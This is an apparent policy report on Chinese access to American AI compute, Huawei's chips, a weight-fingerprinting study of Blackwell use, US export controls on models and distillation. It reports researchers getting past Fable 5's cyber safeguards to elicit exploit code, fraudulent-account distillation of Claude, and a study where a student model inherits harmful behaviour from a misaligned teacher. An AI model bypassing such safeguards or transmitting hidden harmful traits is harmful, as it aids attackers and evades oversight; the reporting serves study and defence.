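Renting is probably now Chinese developers' largest American source of computing power. The Institute for Progress attributes about 1 million H100-equivalents to remote access in 2026, 22% of its total. It expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, nearly a third of the total. The November 2026 rule on data centres with Chinese customers may well prevent that growth.

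ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* likewise puts the rented share at about a fifth in November 2026. But it estimates that rented chips make up a third of the computing power China can use for frontier training, roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Rented chips stand in much larger clusters than domestic ones, and a developer can't train a large model on chips scattered across fifty small sites. ChinaTalk describes its numbers as "illustrative, not gospel", and it has some reason to be cautious, because its April estimate of the rented share was over a third and fell when it built a new model of Chinese supply.

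King estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound starts from the 20 million sold worldwide. About 16 million remain after subtracting chips that went to China or to companies that don't sell cloud services. Subtracting what American frontier developers use leaves about 11 million, and further adjustments leave 9 million that anyone could in principle rent. The lower bound is the total of reported deals with Chinese companies, and King thinks the true number is closer to it.

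Most of the rented chips that outsiders can trace are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. According to ChinaTalk, three Johor sites hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, cites a Financial Times report that the two companies had shifted training of their newest language models to Southeast Asia since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20. DeepSeek kept training in China because it had accumulated enough Nvidia chips before the bans.

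Chinese companies also wanted to own chips in the region. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a disclosure in the US House of Representatives on 19 November 2026. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have added computing power roughly equal to ChinaTalk's estimate of what all Chinese companies rent.

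Outsiders can't always tell rented chips from diverted ones, because intermediaries can buy chips for one stated purpose and supply them for another. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of one intermediary, Megaspeed, which reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. One estimate may therefore count chips as rented while another counts the same chips as smuggled.

### Huawei's chips and how many it can make

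Huawei's main chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Huawei rates it at about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 12,800, or 0.8 H100-equivalents. It has 128 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and reads from it almost as fast as the H100 does, at 3.2 terabytes a second.

The 950 series followed in 2026. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap listed the same arithmetic performance for both versions, 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That is a TPP of 8,000, about half that of an H100. The 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, while the 950DT, which Huawei intends for training, reaches 4 terabytes a second. The 950 series has a lower TPP than the 910C, which joins two processors in one package, but it adds faster links between chips and support for 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which take up less memory.

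David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that the 950PR still lags the H100, which dates from 2022. He estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and says the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. The Institute for Progress did not expect Huawei to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. ServerNews reports that Huawei has since moved up the release of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027. It would still arrive about three years after the H200.

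Huawei can partly make up for weak chips by using more of them, but only if it can get them made. SMIC, which manufactures them, is limited to 7-nanometre production, several generations behind TSMC, because it can't buy the best equipment. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* nevertheless argues that SMIC has spare capacity. It forecasts that Ascend processors will need at most 20,000 silicon wafers a month, while SMIC's advanced capacity will reach a conservatively estimated 60,000 a month in 2026. If SMIC made nothing else, it could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year.

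Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, and the December 2024 controls cut Huawei off from foreign suppliers of it. ServerNews reports that Epoch AI considers the memory shortage the main obstacle to higher output. A processor without this memory is of no use for large models, so the processor forecasts are less encouraging for Huawei than they appear. Epoch AI expects that China won't close the gap this decade even if Huawei keeps to its roadmap and Chinese memory makers meet their targets. In the longer term, Huawei hopes to stack layers of circuitry, but the first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's equivalent.

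Estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 differ severalfold. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. This is about 150,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, since a B300 does roughly 2.4 times the 16-bit arithmetic of an H100. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes a far higher output of two million chips, based on numbers deliberately favourable to Huawei. Huawei's output is small next to American production under either estimate, equal to 1–2% of US output under the first and about 4% of Nvidia's under the second.

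Huawei's own figures seem compatible with the lower range. The company says it has put more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 A3 systems into operation. A full system holds 384 Ascend 910Cs, so 1,000 full systems would contain 384,000 chips, or about 310,000 H100-equivalents. However, Huawei also sells chips in smaller systems.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | about 150,000 in 2024; some 64,000 in one quarter of 2026 | calculated from Blablová and Rahman's chip count and Nvidia's sales |
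| Diverted chips | 660,000 through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI |
| Rented chips | 1 to 1.2 million in 2026 | Institute for Progress, ChinaTalk |
| Huawei's chips | about 150,000 to 400,000 made in 2026 | Institute for Progress, converted from B300-equivalents |

The rows don't add up to a total, because some cover a year's supply and others everything in use, and the table leaves out older stocks and other Chinese chipmakers. The Institute for Progress expects chips of American design to provide about 65% of China's computing power in 2027 and Chinese designs to provide the rest, about 3 million H100-equivalents. That would require Huawei to make far more chips in 2027 than it apparently made in 2026, or smaller makers such as Cambricon to contribute a lot.

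### What moving from CUDA to CANN costs

A developer that gets enough Ascends still has to make its programs work on them. Huawei's adapter handles ordinary PyTorch operations. But developers of large models write their own CUDA routines for the steps that take the most time, such as attention, and tune them to the way an Nvidia chip moves data. These routines won't run on an Ascend, so engineers have to rewrite them for a chip that divides the work differently.

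They must then check that the new routines give the right results. Two kinds of chip can round numbers slightly differently, and each training step builds on the one before, so a small error may go unnoticed until the model stops improving days later. Thousands of chips must also exchange results after every step, through Huawei's communication software instead of Nvidia's. One slow or faulty connection can hold up the whole run. Unless the developer stops using Nvidia chips altogether, it has to maintain two versions of its software.

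Poor tuning also reduces how much work the hardware does. Suppose an H100 achieves 35% of its rated speed in a training run, while a 910C achieves only 25%. The 910C's rated speed is 0.8 times the H100's, but it does only about 0.57 times as much work (0.8 × 25/35). Estimates in H100-equivalents ignore this difference, so they probably overstate what Chinese chips contribute to training.

DeepSeek seems to have run into some of these problems. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train the successor to its R1 model on Ascends, with Huawei engineers on site, but failed to complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working on using Ascends to run the model. The report relied on unnamed sources, but this split makes technical sense. Running a finished model needs fewer custom routines and smaller groups of chips than training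 one, and engineers can find errors quickly by comparing the answers with those from an Nvidia machine.

### Models that developers say they trained on Chinese chips

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops models, makes the most ambitious claim. It says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large linked groups of chips designed for AI. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a study of published weights, found no trace of Nvidia chips in Meituan's released models. This is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it, because unusual software running on Nvidia chips might also leave no trace. The term "AI ASIC superpods" also doesn't identify the manufacturer, since Huawei calls its linked systems "SuperPoD" but Google's TPUs are ASICs too.

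Baidu, the Chinese search company, designs its own Kunlun chips. It says it used more than 5,000 of them to train Qianfan-VL, a family of models that handle images as well as text. The largest of these models has 70 billion parameters. If Baidu's account is accurate, Kunlun chips can support a substantial training run, though this doesn't show that they can support a frontier one.

Huawei-led work on the largest model in DeepSeek's V4 family, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, has more technical documentation. *SLAI T-Rex*, the paper mentioned earlier, describes post-training this model on Ascends in enough detail for specialists to examine, although Huawei makes the chips and has an obvious interest in the result. More importantly, post-training usually takes far less computing power than the original training, and this project began with weights that DeepSeek had already trained. According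 to Unemployment Labs, those weights carry traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Independent records of training on Ascend are scarce. In its audit of popular models, Hugging Face found only one notable developer, Zhipu AI, that named Ascend in its training documents. Press reports suggest that DeepSeek and others may have trained on Ascend without disclosing it. Zhipu also still uses Nvidia chips. Unemployment Labs found traces of Nvidia's Hopper chips in the newest GLM model it could read. A developer can therefore truthfully say it trains on Chinese chips even if it starts training its main language models on American ones.

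### Traces of Blackwell in published weights

Unemployment Labs published its study, written by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, on 12 November 2026. US officials and journalists had already alleged that Chinese developers were using Blackwell chips, but had offered no technical evidence. DePue looked for such evidence in the developers' models.

Before training starts, software fills a model with values that only appear random. PyTorch produces them with a generator called Philox, which turns a number called the seed into a fixed sequence. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce it.

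The chip fills a large table of weights by dividing the work among its processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Each core runs 2,048 threads, or streams of work, at once. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Hopper chips have 132 cores, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. An H100 thus runs 132 × 2,048 = 270,336 threads at once, and a B300 runs 303,104. Each thread draws values from its own part of the sequence. After every thread has filled one position in the table, the threads continue in the same order from the next free position.

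The number of threads affects where each value goes in the table. Suppose thread A draws the values A1, A2 and so on, and the values from threads B, C and D are labelled the same way. With three threads, the table begins A1, B1, C1, A2, B2, C2. With four, it begins A1, B1, C1, D1, A2, B2. The tables differ from the fourth position onwards, even though the seed is the same. In the same way, an H100 and a B300 with the same seed will put many of the same values in different places.

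Training overwrites most starting values, but some remain. A language model has a row of weights for every word, word fragment or symbol in its vocabulary. If a symbol never appears in the training data, its row in the published file is still at or close to its starting values.

DePue compared these surviving values with those that different seeds and core counts would have produced, about 6 trillion combinations in all. With so many attempts, some unrelated numbers will match fairly well by luck. DePue measured the matches in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which a match exceeds ordinary random variation, and expected the best lucky match to reach about 8. The best matches for the six models lie between 49 and 1,385 sigma, too high for luck to be a plausible explanation.

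To check for systematic errors, DePue applied the method to 24 models whose developers had publicly said what hardware they used, and the results matched their statements every time. For example, Nvidia used the GB200 for one phase of training Nemotron-3 Ultra, according to the model's technical report, and the method found the expected 152 cores.

The study also tried to recreate starting values on real chips. DePue selected 469 rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that a B300 reproduced 445 of them bit for bit. Another 16 matched closely, and training had partly changed the remaining 8. An H100 could not reproduce the rows. For the older DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek says it trained on Hopper chips, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. For Moonshot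 AI's Kimi K3, a rented GB200 matched all 13 surviving rows.

The study found Blackwell traces in six models from four companies:

| Company | Model | Released in 2026 | Matching chips | Latest earlier model with Hopper traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | April | B200 or B300 | V3 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | April | GB200 or GB300 | V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July | GB200 or GB300 | Kimi K2.5 |
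| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November | GB200 or GB300 | Kimi K2.5 |
| MiniMax | M3 | June | B200 or B300 | M2.7 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | October | GB200 or GB300 | Ling-3.0-flash |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, so it may be K3 with more post-training. If so, the six models represent five original training runs. The table also leaves out Kimi K2.7-Code, an in-between case that Moonshot posted six weeks before K3. Moonshot built it on its older Hopper weights, but a small part of it matches a B200 or B300.

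The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all had traces of Hopper chips and none of Blackwell. These companies may still have used restricted chips, because the H800, H100 and H200 leave the same traces, and Washington has not allowed unrestricted sales of the H100 to China since October 2022. The method cannot examine closed models, including ByteDance's. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance's use.

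### What the fingerprints leave open

The surviving values identify the chip that created a model's starting weights, but not the chips that trained it afterwards. A developer could create the starting weights on one machine in a few minutes and then copy them to thousands of others. Developers usually have little reason to do this, since the cluster that will train the model can create the weights itself. Unemployment Labs therefore reasonably infers, without claiming proof, that the model was probably also trained on Blackwell chips.

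The patterns could also have come from AMD's MI300X, which can be set up to work with 148 or 152 cores. Small numerical differences rule this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and DePue considers it very unlikely for the other five models. Using the MI300X would also involve restricted American chips, since it too needs a licence for China.

The weights contain no information about where the chips were, who owned them or how the developer got access. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with GB300 chips and of using more of them in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the White House said Moonshot had trained K3 on the chips in Thailand. The study supports part of this, since K3's starting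 values match those produced on a GB200 or GB300. It can't confirm that the chips were in Thailand or show whether they were smuggled or rented, because the values would be the same either way.

That difference determines whether anyone broke the law. All six models came out before the November rule took effect. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwell chips abroad at the time, although BIS now claims that its older rules already covered some rentals. Smuggling the chips into China would clearly have been illegal. DeepSeek's stock of older Nvidia chips does not explain its results, and Washington never permitted sales of Blackwell chips to China, so the company must have obtained access to newer chips elsewhere.

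Outsiders have only partly checked the study. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed the findings independently, but does not name them. He has published the code, but Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* cites a 14 November analysis that found the public files covered only five sets of weights, not including DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The known cases and exact matches still make the central finding for DeepSeek-V4-Flash hard to dismiss, while the case for K3.1-Pro depends more on trusting DePue's work.

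The study's estimates of how many chips each developer used are much less certain. DePue calculates them without the fingerprints. He multiplies a model's active parameters (those it uses for each word) by the amount of training text and by six to approximate the number of operations. He then divides this by the length of the run and by a chip's speed, which he assumes is 35% of its maximum.

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test of this formula because DeepSeek disclosed that the model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The formula puts the training run at 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At 35% of its 16-bit speed, an H800 does about 346 trillion operations a second, so the run should take about 2.6 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million for the whole run. The formula works well here, but for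 the newer models both the efficiency and the length of the run are guesses.

In its current text, Unemployment Labs gives a best estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for Kimi K3, with a range of 1,000 to 8,000, and 2,000 to 2,500 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The estimates for all five runs total 6,600 to 9,250. Some press accounts give higher numbers, including 4,500 for K3 and 12,000 in all. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the researchers are not confident in these estimates. If they are roughly right, the runs used a tiny part of the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent, and a fairly small number of chips getting past the controls could be enough to train a good model.

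### Separation in training

Present evidence does not support the claim that Chinese developers train their models on separate hardware. Nine of the ten Chinese developers discussed in the Unemployment Labs study started training their newest readable models on Nvidia chips, and four of them had recently moved to a newer Nvidia generation. Meituan may be an exception. Baidu's Kunlun work and the post-training on Ascend show that Chinese chips can handle parts of training, but there is no well-documented case of a leading Chinese language model trained entirely on them.

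Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November 2026, was behind schedule and that, according to one source, the November rule could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that its major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all overseas computing power. Both sources are unnamed, and developers might have reasons to blame Washington for a late model. But Zhipu has done more documented work on Ascend than its rivals, so it should be among the developers best prepared to do without rented Nvidia chips. If the rule delays even Zhipu, Chinese chips are not yet a full substitute.

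The rule may push developers towards the separation that has not happened so far. Analysts quoted by Lin think Ascend systems could partly fill the gap by 2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do.

### Separation in running models

Chinese chips have made more progress in running models than in training them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they already run popular models but are only beginning to power training. The software for running models is easier to adapt, and Beijing wants companies to prioritize domestic processors for this work. ChinaTalk estimates that running models and other AI services accounts for more than three-quarters of demand, or about 431,000 of a minimum 558,000 H100-equivalents, although this includes recommendation and surveillance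 systems as well as chatbots.

But needing so many chips also makes shortages harder to avoid. A developer can rent a few thousand chips for three months to train a model, and then need many times that number for as long as people use it. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes this problem in the summer of 2025, when Moonshot apologised for Kimi K2's slowness days after its launch and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model because it feared similar trouble. In 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia graphics cards, which suggests that domestic chips had still not met the demand.

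Users outside China mostly run Chinese models on American hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and has to run in the cloud on advanced chips, almost all of them made by American companies. A model may therefore be trained on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, then run with the same weights on Ascend chips for Chinese users and on Nvidia chips for American users.

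## Restrictions on models and the copying of model outputs

A Chinese company that wants to use an American model such as Claude or ChatGPT may face three obstacles. The developer may refuse to serve it, the US government may require a licence, and the Chinese government may forbid it to offer the model to the public. These obstacles are independent, so Anthropic would still turn away Chinese-owned companies if the US government dropped all its controls on AI.

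### Developers that refuse Chinese customers

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, but some Chinese developers built products on its models through its API, which lets other programs call a model. In June 2024 OpenAI told them that from 9 July it would block API traffic from countries it did not support. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu AI quickly offered to take over the affected customers. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said its service to customers in China would not change.

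Anthropic already refused users in China. In September 2025 it also began to refuse companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported country. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data with the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Fourteen months after Anthropic's change, BIS applied a similar ownership test in its rule on rented chips.

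These are commercial terms. A developer can change them at any time, and can turn away customers that US law allows it to serve.

### China's filing system

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public within the country. Every such service must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, before it launches, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). More than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as evidence that an industry can move fast even when review is required before release.

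The same system is a barrier to foreign developers. The rules hold providers responsible under Chinese content law for their models' output, though no rule excludes foreign models by name. The regulator can have foreign services blocked if they don't comply. Apple, which offers ChatGPT on iPhones elsewhere, chose Alibaba as its partner for iPhones in China.

The rules exempt companies and research institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the public. The rules close the consumer market, but they don't in themselves prevent a Chinese laboratory from studying an American model or training on its outputs.

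### The licence requirement for model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first US attempt to control models rather than chips. It created a category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 training operations, about 30 times what DeepSeek used for V3. BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

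BIS exempted published weights from the licence requirement. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful open-weight model, so the threshold would rise as more powerful open models were published. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, American developers could have exported the weights of any closed model that took fewer without a licence, presumably because a buyer abroad could download something comparable. This assumes that operations are a good measure of power, which is doubtful when some developers train much more efficiently than others.

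The rule also covered weights made abroad on chips that depend on American technology. In principle, a Chinese developer that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia could have needed a US licence to bring its own model to China. But the rule did not stop a user in Beijing from querying a model on an American server, because the weights stay on the server.

BIS never enforced any of this. According to Holland & Knight, the rule on rented chips formally removed the category on 19 November 2026.

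### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers of advanced AI to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The scheme was voluntary, and the order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing, as the law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one developer.

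Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

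Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter required a licence to give either model to any foreign person, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

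The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the department can place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
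- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, under which BIS can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second provision fits the order badly. A concern about Chinese and Russian intelligence might justify refusing Chinese and Russian customers, but Lutnick's order applied worldwide, covering even a Canadian accountant, for example. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

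It is also doubtful that giving someone access to a model counts as an export. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable 5 sends prompts and gets answers, and never receives the model's weights, architecture or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Its authority over rented chips is uncertain for much the same reason. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

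Anthropic complied but disputed the facts. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the finding narrow and said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could also write the exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", in the words of a Fox Business headline. Fox Business also reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

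On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a list of questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. If open-weight models did, foreigners could have downloaded the same capability that the order withheld from them.

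Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models in a letter seen by Reuters, and access returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that he set no criteria for doing so and provided for no hearing or appeal. The firm is not neutral, since it represented Legion LegalTech, a customer that had sued to overturn the order.

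Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers, to block the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

Legion dropped its lawsuit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the case did not settle whether the government can treat access to a model as an export.

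The order made little difference to the divide between American and Chinese AI, because Anthropic already refused service to users in China and to most Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Nearly everyone the order newly cut off was outside China, and many were in allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the state producing the models has now shown it can withdraw that access within days. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release as a response to the order, but a model can't be trained in a day, so at most Z.ai adjusted the release's timing and marketing.

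The U.S. government has also limited access without issuing an order. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at the government's request. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, according to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

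### What a student model can learn from answers

Distillation may be the best argument for treating access to a model as an export. If a rival can rebuild a model's abilities by training on enough of its answers, sending those answers abroad is a little like sending the model. Harvard Law Review expects the Commerce Department to argue this way, but finds a precedent against it. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The legal argument may therefore fail even if the technical one is sound. The strength of the technical argument depends on how much one model can learn from another's answers.

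A language model gives every possible next word a probability. In the fullest form of distillation, the student model learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives "Paris" 90%, "Lyon" 4% and "banana" almost nothing, the student also learns that Lyon is a more sensible mistake than banana. A rival who queries a closed model usually sees only the words it outputs, so the student needs many more answers to learn the same thing. The rival then trains the student in the usual way, to predict the text of those answers.

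Copying a stronger model's outputs can improve a small model far more than trial and error does. For its 2025 paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained the same base model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers it found by itself, and that version solved only 47%.

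The conditions were favourable, though. R1 writes out its reasoning, so the student could be trained on every step, whereas American developers often hide or summarise their models' reasoning. The base model had also already learned a great deal of mathematics. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that copying achieved less when weaker open models were trained on ChatGPT's answers. The students picked up ChatGPT's style, and human raters thought them nearly as good, but they hardly improved on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well, such as recalling facts.

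Distillation works best when the teacher model's answers show the student model how to use knowledge it already has. The student cannot acquire a vast store of facts from a modest number of answers, and it learns nothing directly from answers that the teacher's safeguards withhold. Distillation helps a company short of compute by reducing the amount it needs for post-training, but the company still has to train a strong base model first, which takes most of the chips.

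A developer that loses access to American chips can still build on American models through distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Distillation can also shorten a lag, although a student that only imitates can't begin until its teacher is available and usually ends up somewhat worse. A developer can do better by having the student attempt problems and using the teacher to grade the attempts. The student may then find solutions that the teacher would not have written.

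### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on the work of American developers. Anthropic published figures 11 days later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

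| Company | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | use of software tools, programming, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming and use of software tools |

In April, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee went further in their November report, attributing much of China's "apparent progress" to capabilities extracted from American models.

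The three companies did not immediately respond to press requests for comment on Anthropic's figures, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the broader allegations groundless. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but the web pages it collected for V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. This seems plausible, since such text has been common on the web since 2023. For the same reason, a Chinese model calling itself ChatGPT, as V3 sometimes did, is weak evidence of deliberate copying.

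Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures, which rest on its own account records. Some of the exchanges it counted may have been ordinary programming help for the companies' engineers. For comparison, DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to teach the Qwen model. Even if every exchange became training data, DeepSeek's alleged total is less than a fifth of that number, while MiniMax's is about 16 times that number. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who trains open models, argued the day after Anthropic's post that DeepSeek's exchanges were too few to have much effect on its models overall.

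If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 26 billion tokens, under 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is small next to the original training data but would be very large for a post-training set, so the alleged copying could have meaningfully improved programming and tool use in MiniMax's models, and perhaps Moonshot's. This does not establish the committees' claim about Chinese progress as a whole. Supporting that claim would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which outsiders cannot do with Chinese developers' models.

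### Whether values and refusals come across

Chinese models that learn from Claude's answers might also learn what Claude refuses and what it judges right or wrong. This must happen to some extent, because a model trained on refusals will imitate them, but the model's developer picks the questions and can throw away any answers it dislikes. What the model learns therefore depends more on what its developer wants than on Claude's values. For example, Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. If so, an American model's answers were used to train a Chinese model to follow Beijing's rules.

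The answers might still carry traits that the developer cannot see. Cloud, Le and colleagues tested this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it produce thousands of sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In a more worrying version, they first trained the teacher to write insecure code, which made it give harmful answers in general. They trained the student only on this teacher's numbers, after removing any with sinister associations such as 666. The student gave harmful answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions, compared with under 1% for students of normal teachers.

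The effect largely depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. To see why in a simple case, let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher. On any prompt, this change shifts the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects the output. A student with the same starting weights has the same J, so one small training step towards the teacher's output moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is Δ·JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|², which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the prompt has nothing to do with owls. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the step may move it towards the teacher or away from it.

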